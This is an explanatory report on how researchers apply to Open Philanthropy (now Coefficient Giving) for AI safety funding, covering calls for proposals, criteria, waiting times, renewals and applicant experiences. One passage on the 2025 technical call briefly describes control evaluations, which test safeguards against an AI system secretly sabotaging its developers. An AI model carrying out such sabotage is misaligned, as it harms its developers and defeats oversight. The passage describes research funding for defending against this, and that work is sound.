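# What Applicants and Grantees Report About Open Philanthropy's AI Safety Grantmaking

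## How AI safety groups and researchers apply to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a San Francisco organisation that recommends grants to promising charitable projects. It is the largest funder of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. Its other causes include malaria, lead poisoning, farm animal welfare and housing.

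### The money and the new name

Good Ventures supplies most of the money for the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Forbes India reported that by late 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna had given away more than $4 billion, with about $10 billion left in the foundation and another $11 billion in Moskovitz's own fortune. A little of this wealth comes from Moskovitz's 2021 investment in the AI company Anthropic. In early 2025 the couple moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle.

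Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes totalled over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The growing role of other donors was the main reason for its new name, Coefficient Giving, announced on 18 November (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its director of communications wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that its staff had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and outsiders still thought the two were the same organisation. People also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations.

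According to the same post, "open" stood partly for unusual transparency in 2014, when staff published notes from nearly every conversation with experts. They gave that up as the organisation grew. When the organisation changed its name, it also turned its internal programs into funds that other donors can join. Each fund now shows its own featured grants, replacing a single central database.

The funder's share of AI safety money depends on what is counted. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts the 2025 total at over $400 million, an unpublished figure that the funder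 shared with the guide's writer. The $351 million may leave out some policy grants, since its label does not mention them. The guide also cites an estimate that the funder provided well over half of all AI safety philanthropy through 2024.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with the funder's own figures. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy totalled $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. The field would then have received $450–750 million, and $168 million is between 22 and 37 percent of that. Presumably the two estimates define "AI safety" differently. Some money may also be counted twice. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that its numbers are often best guesses and that double counting can occur when, for example, Coefficient Giving funds another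 organisation on the list. The public figures are therefore consistent with Coefficient Giving providing anywhere from about a fifth to well over half of the field's funding. Its lead over the next funders is much clearer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which regularly supports AI safety groups, put about $34 million into AI in 2025 according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, roughly a tenth of Coefficient Giving's sum.

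### Teams and ways in

An applicant in AI safety will probably deal with one of three teams. The technical AI safety team funds research on AI models. The AI governance and policy team covers laws, institutions and the think tanks that study them. The capacity building team pays for courses, fellowships and career changes that bring new people into the field. The team names have changed over time. A newsletter that Open Philanthropy (2025) sent two weeks before it changed its own name listed a grant to the research group FAR.AI under "Navigating Transformative AI" and one to BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Since 2025, another team has planned for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years.

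The program officer is the most important person on a team for an applicant, because they investigate the application and recommend whether to fund it. Job titles for this role vary (program associate, senior program officer), and Open Philanthropy's documents often use "grant investigator."

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* states that staff identify most grantees directly and only occasionally run open calls. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers look for leads at conferences, read new work and ask the researchers what they would do with a million dollars, or think up an organisation and then search for somebody to found it. The funder describes no separate procedure for referrals, meaning introductions through someone the program officer knows, but they are one way of getting noticed. Approval can be very fast once staff notice someone. Just 12 days after a first conversation,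 they approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

Everyone else depends on the public calls. A request for proposals (RFP) describes the work a funder wants to support and how to apply, and a single one can bring in 500 projects. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, is a broader call for people who want to start new AI safety initiatives. The remaining route is a renewal, a further grant to an organisation whose earlier grant is ending.

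### One application from start to finish

Two hypothetical researchers in London want two years of salaries to work out how governments should collect reports of AI accidents. They know nobody at Open Philanthropy, so they apply through its call for proposals on AI governance.

Applicants first send an expression of interest (EOI), a short form that Open Philanthropy uses to decide whom to invite to submit a full proposal. According to the terms reproduced on Granted AI, a website that collects grant notices, academics, non-profits, people in industry and independent researchers may all apply, and staff assess the forms as they come in. Applicants can let Open Philanthropy share their materials with other donors. It plans to keep the form open indefinitely but may close it temporarily if it lacks the staff to review submissions.

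If a program officer had found the pair, their application would have gone through an extra step at this point, which the funder calls "Strong Interest". After a first conversation, the officer writes a short note for senior colleagues, so that staff don't ask applicants for detailed information about grants that are unlikely to be approved. Staff may skip this step for open-call applicants and for renewals of about the same size as the previous grant.

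After an invited applicant submits a full proposal, a program officer investigates, asking about the work, the case for its impact, the obstacles the applicant expects, and what they would do with a smaller or larger grant than they requested. Coefficient Giving estimates that a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. The applicant's hours go mostly into discussion. On an older version of the process page, Open Philanthropy told applicants to expect less writing at the start and much more discussion by email and phone, with at most an informal project description of a few pages. This process is unfamiliar to applicants used to the long forms and fixed deadlines of government grants, and much depends on the conversations.

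Program officers also talk to applicants' former colleagues and neutral experts, because applicants have reason to shade the truth. According to 80,000 Hours, most judgments in AI safety rest on some mix of personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, discussion with peers and the results of similar grants. This is quite different from using a scoring rubric, which rates every application on the same written criteria.

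The officer investigating the grant writes up the case, and colleagues with the power to approve it usually decide within one or two weeks, without asking the applicant for anything more. Since the funder loosened its procedure in 2026, a typical grant needs the active approval of only one person besides the investigator. Turnaround time is the time from application to decision. It is easy to confuse with the time to a first reply or the time to payment, and an applicant may wait much longer for one than for another.

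Coefficient Giving calls a yes at this stage "conditional approval" because it generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to a partner, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs legal checks and makes the payment. More than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

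For a US charity, the check is little more than a lookup in the tax authority's database. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that the London pair must have a legally formed organisation with a bank account in its own name, or else find a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that can receive the money for them. Because the new group is foreign, it goes through one of two US compliance procedures, which commonly take 45 to 90 days, and the funder checks its key people against sanctions lists. Lobbying brings further questions. It is the usual business of a 501(c)(4), a US non-profit that may lobby without the limits on ordinary charities but whose donors get no tax deduction.

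Coefficient Giving reports that its median time from approval to payment in 2024 was 22 days for US non-profits and for individuals, 40 for non-profits abroad, 50 for US universities and 76 for universities elsewhere. Open Philanthropy earlier warned that especially complicated grants could take three to six months or longer at this stage alone. Spending before the grant's official start date does not count towards the grant, so if the London pair hire an assistant after conditional approval but before that date, they pay for the first weeks themselves.

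Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) requires little paperwork from grantees once they have received the money. The program officer usually checks in every six months, by phone or with a form. Grantees file formal reports only where the law or a partner requires them, as is often the case for groups abroad. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation collects some of these reports, which Coefficient Giving staff usually don't see. Grantees who need more time should ask at least a month before the grant's end date, because otherwise they must return any unspent money.

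As a grant nears its end, the grantee's runway, the number of months it can operate on the money it holds, becomes important. Renewal requires another investigation, similar to the first but with more attention to what the group has done. For an account of the whole grant process, the funder refers readers to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, a guide from a different team. That team aims to start the renewal process at least three months before a renewable grant closes. If it decides against renewal, it often gives an "exit grant", another year of funding at the same level, but does not guarantee one. AI safety groups cannot assume that the team funding them follows the same practice.

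### What a refusal costs

Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many good proposals because it wants to prioritize the grants it considers most important. Its refusals matter more than other funders' mainly because of its size. An applicant rejected by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a smaller, separate fund that also supports AI safety work, can still apply to Coefficient Giving. The funders that remain after a rejection from Coefficient Giving have far less to give, and a group with a budget of several million dollars may find that none of them can fund it.

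A rejection can also affect a group's later applications to other funders. 80,000 Hours advises new grantmakers that other funders may have passed over a proposal for good reasons, and that they should try to find out whether this happened. So a rejected group may have to explain the rejection to the next funder, perhaps without knowing the reason, which may have nothing to do with quality. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that Good Ventures declines some opportunities its advisers consider outstanding, giving the example of some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy.

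In October 2025, Open Philanthropy was also advising over 20 other donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. This may help applicants, because staff can refer a project that Good Ventures will not fund to a donor who will. But it also means that the same staff advise on some of the field's other funding. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors independently, and Open Philanthropy has said it is glad that they do.

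A small fund's refusal can hurt nearly as much as one from Open Philanthropy. Many leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, so a dollar from elsewhere can bring in about a dollar from Good Ventures. A group that a small fund turns down may therefore miss out on a similar amount from Good Ventures.

The imbalance could shrink. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Berger expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, reports that Anthropic has since done so, but suspects that existing funders, including Moskovitz, are also heavily exposed to AI. If so, an AI crash would reduce both existing and new funding.

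### Who speaks in public

An organisation that depends on one funder's grants has an obvious reason not to criticise that funder under its own name, and one that hopes to apply again has nearly the same reason. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that positive feedback can be hard to believe because some of it may come from the grantmaker's position of power. 80,000 Hours discloses in the same guide that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and the writer's former employer. In its advice to grantees, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that funders have unusual difficulty getting honest comments, and it offers a confidential channel through an outside company for complaints about misconduct.

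People who complain in public are therefore likely to be those with less to lose, such as applicants who have left the field or have other funding, and a few who feel strongly enough to take the risk. Satisfied grantees have little reason to write about the process. Those who gave up after one unanswered form, or who never applied because they knew nobody, probably leave no public record, and their number is hard to guess.

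Public information includes the funder's documents about its own procedure and applicants' posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people in AI safety, where staff occasionally reply. One applicant has published a rejection letter. Some grantees have described their dealings with program officers, and others have described the scramble for emergency money after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to the field. Surveys are another source, but they cover only people who chose to answer. Grant records are the most solid source on who received how much, because the funder by default publishes basic information on every grant it makes, but they leave out the people it turned down.

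## The funder's own documents on its process

Open Philanthropy's most specific statements to applicants are in its calls for proposals, and it changed several of them while people were still applying. Most of the numbers in the calls are response times that staff "aim" or "expect" to meet. Firm promises, such as that every applicant will get an answer, are rare. The only measured results cover the period after staff have approved a grant.

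### The technical AI safety call of 2025

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited applications until 15 April 2025. Staff expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and had more available if enough good applications came in. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial AI models to a new research organisation. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. Staff encouraged people to send one even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant, partly because the call was an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

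Second-hand summaries of the call give two weeks as the time to a first reply. The call gives that figure as a target in two places. In the introduction, staff "aim to respond within two weeks to invite strong applicants", which leaves open when weaker applicants will hear. In the logistics section, they expect to respond to each EOI within two weeks. Staff also wrote, without hedging, that they would let applicants know whether they planned to investigate further, but they gave no date for this.

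Open Philanthropy first said it would do its best to decide within roughly two months of the application. A later version, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), counts the two months from the day staff receive the full proposal, and recommends sending that proposal within six weeks of an invitation. An applicant who got a reply after two weeks and took six weeks to write the proposal would therefore wait about four months from EOI to decision, twice as long as the first version suggested. The change may only have been a clarification, since staff can hardly decide on a proposal they don't have yet. But someone who relied on the first version to plan when to leave a job could have expected a decision two months too early.

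After the deadline, Open Philanthropy kept the form open until 15 July for applicants whom staff had told to "revise and resubmit". It also accepted other late EOIs, but with a high bar, and warned that replies would be slower because most staff had moved on to later stages of the project. It then dropped the July deadline for full proposals and kept considering them into August and September, but warned that the bar would keep rising. Applicants could mark urgent projects as time-sensitive, and staff would try to prioritize them.

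Open Philanthropy (2025) gives its criteria in a separate guide to 21 research areas. Each area has "eligibility" criteria, which a proposal must meet, and "nice-to-have" criteria. Control evaluations, for example, test whether safeguards would hold if an AI system were secretly trying to sabotage its developers. To be eligible, a proposal needs realistic tasks that give a malicious model an opportunity to do harm, a team that designs the safeguards, and an opposing team that tries to defeat them. Staff preferred settings where ordinary computer security would not be enough.

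Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites and set a high bar for three others, including entirely new approaches to controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. A researcher could use this information to check whether a project fitted before spending time on it. The call does not explain how staff would choose between two eligible proposals, and it does not mention feedback for rejected applicants. A "revise and resubmit" reply meant that staff might want a different version, but Open Philanthropy did not specify how much guidance came with it.

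### The AI governance call

The AI governance call was open by October 2024 and closed on 25 January 2026. The final version of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covers six subject areas, from the technical means of enforcing rules to law and international agreements. Staff suggested spending no more than an hour on the expression of interest (EOI), assuming the applicant already had a plan. They planned to reply to every EOI, aiming to do so within three weeks and to answer most within one, though they might need longer if they had to consult outside advisers or many EOIs arrived at once.

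Successful applicants then filled in a full proposal, which Coefficient Giving expected to take two to six hours. Staff aimed to tell them within another three weeks whether an investigation would go ahead. If so, staff introduced them to the person who would run it.

If staff used all the time they allowed themselves, the two London researchers from the earlier example would wait three weeks for a reply to their EOI and three more to learn whether anyone would investigate their proposal. An investigation at the long end of the typical range, three months, and two weeks for approval would make the total about five months, not counting their own writing time. The median payment to a non-profit abroad took another 40 days in 2024. If staff instead replied within a week at each point and the investigation took one month, which the published figures also allow, the researchers would have a decision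 in under two months.

This is the only one of the three calls with an explicit policy on feedback. Staff did not plan to give feedback on EOIs "in most instances", because they expected a high volume and wanted to spend their time on the most promising proposals and on prompt replies. The policy covers only EOIs, so an applicant who spent six hours writing a full proposal could not tell from the call whether to expect an explanation if it was rejected.

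### Six criteria and the word "holistically"

Coefficient Giving published six considerations for judging applications to the governance call:

1. Theory of change: does the project have a plausible way of making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe, and does that justify the planned activities?
2. Track record: has the applicant managed similar projects successfully, or shown other signs of promise?
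3. Strategic judgment: does the applicant make careful decisions under uncertainty or time pressure, explain their reasoning openly and pay attention to the size of a problem?
4. Project risks: has the applicant found the most important ways the project could fail or do harm, and ranked them sensibly? A long list of every possible risk counts against this.
5. Cost-effectiveness: is the budget reasonable, including the costs that the project imposes on others, such as evaluators' time?
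6. Scale: is the project the right size? A first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

Staff judged EOIs mainly on the first three and looked at all six in the full proposal.

They also wrote that they evaluate applications "holistically", meaning that they consider the criteria together, so a proposal with a strong plan could succeed despite a weak budget. But they give no weights or pass mark, which leaves very little that an outsider could check. They describe the list of criteria as non-exhaustive, so a consideration that isn't on it could decide the outcome. Two program officers could follow the criteria faithfully and reach opposite decisions on the same proposal.

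There is a reasonable case for not using a scoring rubric. The call was open to fellowships, legal research, unrestricted support for think tanks and a database of AI incidents, and it's hard to see how one rubric could compare them fairly. Rubrics also reward people who are good at writing to them. The drawback is that rejected applicants get no score and, at the EOI stage, usually no comments either. One of them has published the letter staff sent.

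A proposal could be rejected without failing any of the six criteria. On 16 October 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that applications had overwhelmed its staff. It raised the bar instead of closing the call, and said it would now reject some EOIs and proposals it would previously have taken further. A proposal that would have advanced in September could therefore be rejected in November, even though the published criteria had not changed.

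An August 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* has footnotes on the other donors who might see an application. Each gave far less than Open Philanthropy, and together they did not act on most of its recommendations, though Open Philanthropy expected them to give more than $50 million to this area in 2024. Staff told applicants that agreeing to share their materials made funding substantially more likely, but warned that some proposals they liked would still get nothing. The August copy also links to a form for anonymous comments on the call. The final version omits the link, perhaps only because the call had closed by then.

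The London pair's subject was clearly in scope, since the call names protocols for reporting incidents, but they would have faced other difficulties. Staff generally preferred researchers who worked with an established institution, such as a think tank or an academic lab, and people with a record of good research. Two salaries might also come to less than $200,000 a year. Coefficient Giving thought other funders should ideally support projects that small, though it welcomed applications those funders had rejected. So the pair might have needed another funder to reject them before they applied, and would then have had to explain the rejection.

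Coefficient Giving closed the call so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. The head of its governance team had described the same plan in December 2025 in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, which advertised for recruiters to headhunt founders. Staff expect to run more governance calls but have not decided when.

Terms can also change after people have applied. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed to applications on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, the funder announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call. It said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to pay for fewer of them than it had originally announced.

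### Project Tailwind

Project Tailwind, the call for founders that began in September 2026, offers much larger sums and makes weaker commitments about replies. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders describes "pre-seed" grants of $200,000 to $2 million, which give a team 9 to 18 months to test an idea, and "seed" grants of $2 million to $20 million, which fund the launch of an organisation over 18 to 36 months. The funder is also willing to explore grants of $20 million to over $200 million for exceptional founding teams or organisations with a strong record.

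Founders begin by filling in an interest form on Coefficient Giving's page *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, which doesn't state how long the form is or when to expect a reply. Staff invite promising candidates to send a proposal, and may take especially strong ones straight to a short pitch meeting. They aim to make "a rapid decision" after the meeting and to pay shortly afterwards, but the page doesn't give a number of days for either. Coefficient Giving publicised the 12-day approval for Jacob Tsimerman's institute when it launched Tailwind, but this is a single example and probably a flattering one.

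The funder does not expect to respond to every submission, because this is its first call for founders and it can't predict the volume. It also automatically filters out submissions that have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI, or that its software flags as written by AI. Such software can make mistakes, so a founder who wrote their own submission might never hear back, and couldn't tell whether it had been filtered out, considered and refused, or was still awaiting a reply.

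The criteria are mostly about the person. Coefficient Giving wants founders who are ambitious, move quickly, can build excellent teams and can explain how their project would reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is particularly interested in people with any one of several backgrounds, such as machine learning research, security engineering or running a company. The criteria include nothing like the governance call's points on risks and cost-effectiveness, and nothing on feedback.

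Besides its public form, Coefficient Giving announces talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder in *About Project Tailwind*. Staff expect many of their most promising leads to come from these sources. Somebody without contacts in the field therefore relies on the public form, from which the funder seems to expect less and to which it may not reply.

The capacity building team has its own open program. According to Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, staff expect to make most decisions within three months of an application, as long as the applicant answers follow-up questions promptly. Applicants can ask for a faster decision, but staff may not be able to provide one. The document doesn't mention feedback either.

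### Measured times and estimates

The funder's systematic measurements cover payment times. According to the older process page, the median time from approval to payment in 2023 was 25 days for US non-profits, 23 for individuals, 47 for international grantees and 52 for universities. The 2024 medians were slightly shorter for US non-profits and individuals. The other medians are harder to compare because the later page separates universities abroad from those in the US.

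The funder reports median times but not how much longer the slower half of payments took. The starting point is also unclear. Coefficient Giving describes its 2024 figures as running from "Stage 3" to payment. Stage 3 is conditional approval in its current list of stages, but the heading above the figures gives formal approval as the starting point. Stage 3 was formal approval on the older page, so staff probably kept the phrase when they added a stage. The two starting points could give considerably different times where applicants need weeks to settle the paperwork between the approvals, as universities often do.

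The share of approved grants that went through is also measured, based on more than 3,500 grants by early 2025, but it covers only grants that staff had already recommended. None of the calls or process pages gives the share of applicants who succeed.

Open Philanthropy's documents give only estimates for the stages before approval. In early 2025, it estimated that a typical investigation took 2 to 10 hours of the applicant's time. A year later it estimated about 20 hours, though its estimate in months had not changed. It's unclear whether the work had grown or staff had become more realistic. The estimate for complicated grants was six to nine months or more in early 2025, and four to six months a year later. The older page also mentions investigations of a week or less for small or urgent grants, or for organisations that staff know well. In September 2026, the head of AI and biosecurity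 grantmaking wrote that her team had shortened its investigations, but gave no new average. Outsiders must rely mainly on applicants to learn whether staff replied to EOIs within the stated two or three weeks.

### Check-ins and renewal

Different documents apply to successful applicants. When Open Philanthropy began making grants, it assumed that it would review the results of each one in depth and publish the reviews. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) explains why it stopped. The organisation practises "hits-based giving", accepting that many grants will achieve little in the hope that a few will achieve a great deal. Staff learn very little from a detailed report on a failed grant that had a 50 percent chance of working.

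Program officers keep the six-monthly check-ins light, usually a phone call about what is working, what has gone wrong and what comes next. Internally, they record "updates", which raise or lower their expectations of a grant; "lessons" about how to give better; and "impact", meaning major milestones. A new hire or a published paper counts only as an update.

The calls are informal, but Davis wrote that what staff learn in them plays "a central part" in deciding whether to renew a grant and for how much. For a renewal, the investigator skips the early approval stage, returns to the questions from the first investigation and scores the predictions they made then. Davis did not mention whether grantees see those predictions, so a grantee may not realize that the officer is using a call to check them.

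Davis's examples come from other causes. In one, Open Philanthropy had funded a program to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. Only 58 did, which was largely why Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant. Two of the participating farms later secured 59 more visas. Davis acknowledged that the decision may have been premature, although the program may also have already done its job and no longer needed the money.

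That program had a numerical target, but according to Davis, grants for policy work and for building a field rarely show clear success or failure within their term. Much of AI safety funding is of this kind, so renewals probably depend more on the officer's impression of the group.

The current process page keeps the six-month interval for check-ins but adds that some grants, especially smaller ones, may have none. It says any grant "eligible for renewal" will get a new investigation but doesn't explain what makes a grant eligible. The governance call said staff might renew a first grant at a larger size once they had evidence of success, or offer a "top up" before it ended, and it told existing grantees to go directly to their previous investigator. Tailwind founders can ask for more money whenever they are ready, even three months into a pre-seed grant. None of these documents sets a deadline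 for staff to tell an AI safety group that its funding will end.

### What program officers should and shouldn't say

In another blog post, Open Philanthropy published some of its internal guidance on dealing with grantees, covering problems that arise because one side has the money. If a program officer casually mentions that some activity would be good, a grantee may submit a major proposal to do it or change existing plans, even when the grantee has good reasons to think it a bad idea. Open Philanthropy therefore advises officers to make clear when a remark is off the cuff and that they would defer to the grantee's judgment.

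Interest can mislead people in the same way. An applicant who hears mild curiosity may spend weeks planning a project that the funder never seriously considered. Open Philanthropy intends the "Strong Interest" step to catch this early. Until investigators have cleared their level of interest with senior colleagues, they may have to refuse to discuss it. The guidance asks them to explain that they don't want people to plan around them yet. Applicants could easily see the refusal as evasion. Applicants from open calls may not have this safeguard, since staff can skip the step for them.

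Under the guidance, officers should be open by default and make sure people know their real chances of funding and renewal, and the criteria for both. But they should also withhold information that might raise false hopes. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the tension and wrote that it wasn't sure it had the right approach. It wrote the guidance for staff and published it in the hope of getting comments, so an applicant who gets a vague answer can't claim that the funder broke a promise.

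Staff also worried that they heard too little criticism. Planned remedies included asking grantees what they would complain about by the water cooler and seeking out people who are habitually blunt. Open Philanthropy also periodically sends grantees a survey that allows or requires anonymity, but this would miss the people with the most direct experience of being turned down. A reader suggested prizes for grantees who changed the funder's mind. The reply was that such rewards would be hard to get right, and that staff were often looking for smaller comments on how their process affects grantees.

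### Stated terms and gaps

| Document | Speed | Reasons for a refusal | Contact | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety call, 2025 | Targets: two weeks for an EOI; about two months for a decision, counted from the full proposal in the later version | Nothing stated | Short video call for small grants, more discussion for larger ones | Nothing stated |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance call, closed January 2026 | Targets: three weeks for an EOI, one for most; three weeks to decide whether to investigate | None for most EOIs; nothing stated for full proposals | Introduction to the investigator if the proposal goes forward | Possible, perhaps at a larger size; "top up" in some cases |
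| Coefficient Giving, capacity building program | Target: three months for most decisions | Nothing stated | Possible follow-up questions | Nothing stated |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind, September 2026 | "Rapid", with no number of days; no reply to some submissions | Nothing stated | Pitch meeting for chosen candidates | Founders may apply for more at any time |
| Coefficient Giving, process page | Estimate: one to three months to investigate. Measured: median days to payment | Nothing stated | Usually every six months; none for some grants | New investigation if "eligible"; no notice period stated |
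| Davis, post on check-ins, 2018 | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Informal calls about every six months | Check-ins play a central part; shorter procedure |
| Open Philanthropy, post on funder-grantee dynamics | Nothing stated | Officers should share the criteria; nothing on explaining a refusal | Officers should label casual remarks; anonymous survey of grantees | Officers should tell grantees their real chances |

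## Forum reports of waiting times, and the staff's replies

Hardly any applicants have posted the dates they applied and heard back, though doing so would let them test the funder's targets. The longest EA Forum complaints about slow AI safety funding concern the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) or funders in general, and few include dates. The two AI cases at Open Philanthropy with usable dates were both fast, and the public knows this because staff mentioned it.

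### An exchange under a Manifund post

Manifund is a website where people post projects and anyone can fund them in public. On 28 October 2024, its founder posted *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* (Austin, 2024), which asked readers to support five modest projects that large funders had not backed. One was by Gavin Leech, who wanted to repeat the previous year's survey of AI safety for 2024. He had raised $8,000 of the $17,600 he asked for.

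Nine days later Mathieu Putz, an Open Philanthropy employee, commented on the thread. He had already told Leech, who had not applied to Open Philanthropy, that it planned to recommend $5,000 for the overview. Staff had learned of the project from Austin's post, so they found it, considered it and told Leech in less than nine days. Formal approval and payment were still to come, and nobody in the thread gave dates for either.

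This was an easy case because the sum was tiny, Leech had a track record, and the researcher Neel Nanda, who gives away money on Manifund's behalf, had already funded the project up to its minimum. An unknown applicant asking for $300,000 could not expect the same speed.

Putz also pointed out that Leech could have applied through the capacity building team's open call, and worried that people didn't realise how broad the call was. In the comments under *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors*, Austin said he had vaguely known of the call, but it had not seemed right for Leech. The examples on its page looked to him like outreach to the public, whereas Leech was writing for people already in the field. Austin also believed that Open Philanthropy mostly funded projects of $100,000 or more and that smaller ones should go elsewhere. He guessed that the form would take between three hours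 and two days, and a three-month wait seemed too slow to him for a project like this.

Putz largely conceded the first point. On the others, he replied that his team made many grants below $100,000, far more than other Open Philanthropy teams. He said that Leech could have filled in the form in much less than two days, though it was slightly long for a project this small. He guessed that the decision would have taken significantly less than three months, especially if Leech had said he was in a hurry. He thought three months "more defensible" for grants above $500,000, but personally wished his organisation were generally faster.

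The person defending three months was an Open Philanthropy employee, evidently from the capacity building team, since he wrote of "our form" and compared his team with others at the organisation. He was partly speaking for himself, and his estimate for Leech was a guess about an application that was never made. He gave no average waiting time for the applications his team did receive.

He did quote the form, which was more specific than the team's public page. The team wrote there that anyone asking for over $500,000 should expect the full three months, or longer in particularly complex cases. It also said it would tell applicants as soon as it could if it expected a wait of more than three months.

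Austin admitted that he had read "3 months or less" as "about 3 months" because of his experience with how organisations treat their published timelines. That is a sensible habit for an applicant, but it means that a cautious upper limit can put off people who would have had an answer in a few weeks. Because they never apply, any statistics the funder kept on waiting times would not include them.

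Austin reported that Manifund had a longer wait in 2024, when it asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for up to $1.2 million and was granted $90,000 after about five months. He thought the fund was unusually slow that year because it was changing its procedures, and put the usual wait at two to three months. Open Philanthropy's three months would then be roughly normal for a large AI safety funder, and may even be quick compared with older foundations. In a separate discussion of the LTFF's delays, a commenter with long experience of non-profit fundraising guessed that two months is faster than 80 percent of institutional funders.

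Manifund promotes itself partly on speed, so Austin has a reason to stress how much speed matters. His argument is still plausible, because a grantee who knows a month sooner that money is coming can often start hiring a month sooner.

### The dated cases

| Case | Funder | Size | When | First reply | Decision | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leech's overview of AI safety | Open Philanthropy, capacity building team | $5,000 | October–November 2024 | No application; staff contacted him | Informal yes less than nine days after Austin's post | Not reported |
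| Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians | Coefficient Giving, team not named | $10 million | 2026 | Not reported | 12 days after the first conversation | Not reported |
| Manifund, for comparison | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $90,000, after a request for up to $1.2 million | 2024 | Not reported | About five months | Not reported |

Two Open Philanthropy cases are too few to average, and they are probably not typical. Putz was correcting a false impression about small grants. Coefficient Giving was advertising its new speed, and Tsimerman has a Fields Medal in mathematics. As far as is known, neither man applied through an open call, the route for which the funder publishes targets. The table therefore can't show how often staff met the two-week target of the 2025 technical call or the three-week target of the governance call.

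The waits in these cases are also counted from different points. Leech's nine days run from a public post, Tsimerman's 12 from a first conversation and Manifund's five months from an application. An applicant who sends an EOI, gets an invitation and then writes a full proposal could reasonably count the wait from any of these steps, and the totals might differ by two months. A useful report would need the dates of the EOI, the reply, the decision and the arrival of the money.

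### Runway and the date for giving notice

How much a wait matters depends on the applicant's other income and on how soon it has to warn its staff. The following example is a US non-profit with four employees that depends on renewed funding. Its figures are invented except for the payment time, which is Coefficient Giving's 2024 median for US non-profits.

The group holds $240,000 on 1 January and spends $40,000 a month, so it has six months of runway. Closing down properly, with final accounts and the end of a lease, would cost $20,000, which leaves $220,000 for running costs. That covers five and a half months, until 15 June. Its contracts require two months' notice, so it would need to tell staff by 15 April.

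| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The group sends an EOI |
| 15 January | The funder replies after two weeks and invites a full proposal |
| 29 January | The group submits the proposal |
| 15 April | Last day to give notice and still close properly |
| 29 April | The funder approves the grant, three months after the proposal |
| 21 May | The money arrives, 22 days after approval |
| 15 June | Last day the group can pay its staff and still afford to close |

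In this case the funder is on time, and the money arrives more than three weeks before the group would run out of funds. But the decision comes two weeks after the director had to give notice.

On 15 April she can tell four people that they are losing their jobs, knowing that some will have accepted other offers by the time the grant comes through. Or she can say nothing and wait, which risks money she owes to other people. If the funder refuses on 29 April, the group will have about $81,000 left. Two months' notice will take $80,000 of that, leaving about $1,000 for the $20,000 of closing costs.

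The quick first reply helps this group mainly if it is a refusal. A refusal on 15 January would leave three months before the notice date, enough to try a funder that takes two or three months but not one that takes five. An invitation is much less informative because, with no published success rate, the director can't tell whether her chances are now one in five or four in five.

To have a decision by 15 April, she would have had to submit the EOI by 18 December and the proposal by 15 January. To leave time after a refusal to try a second funder that also took three months, she would have needed the refusal by 15 January. That would have meant sending the first EOI around 17 September, when the group still had more than nine months of money. She could instead have applied to both at once, but that would take more time to write, and each funder might wait to see what the other does.

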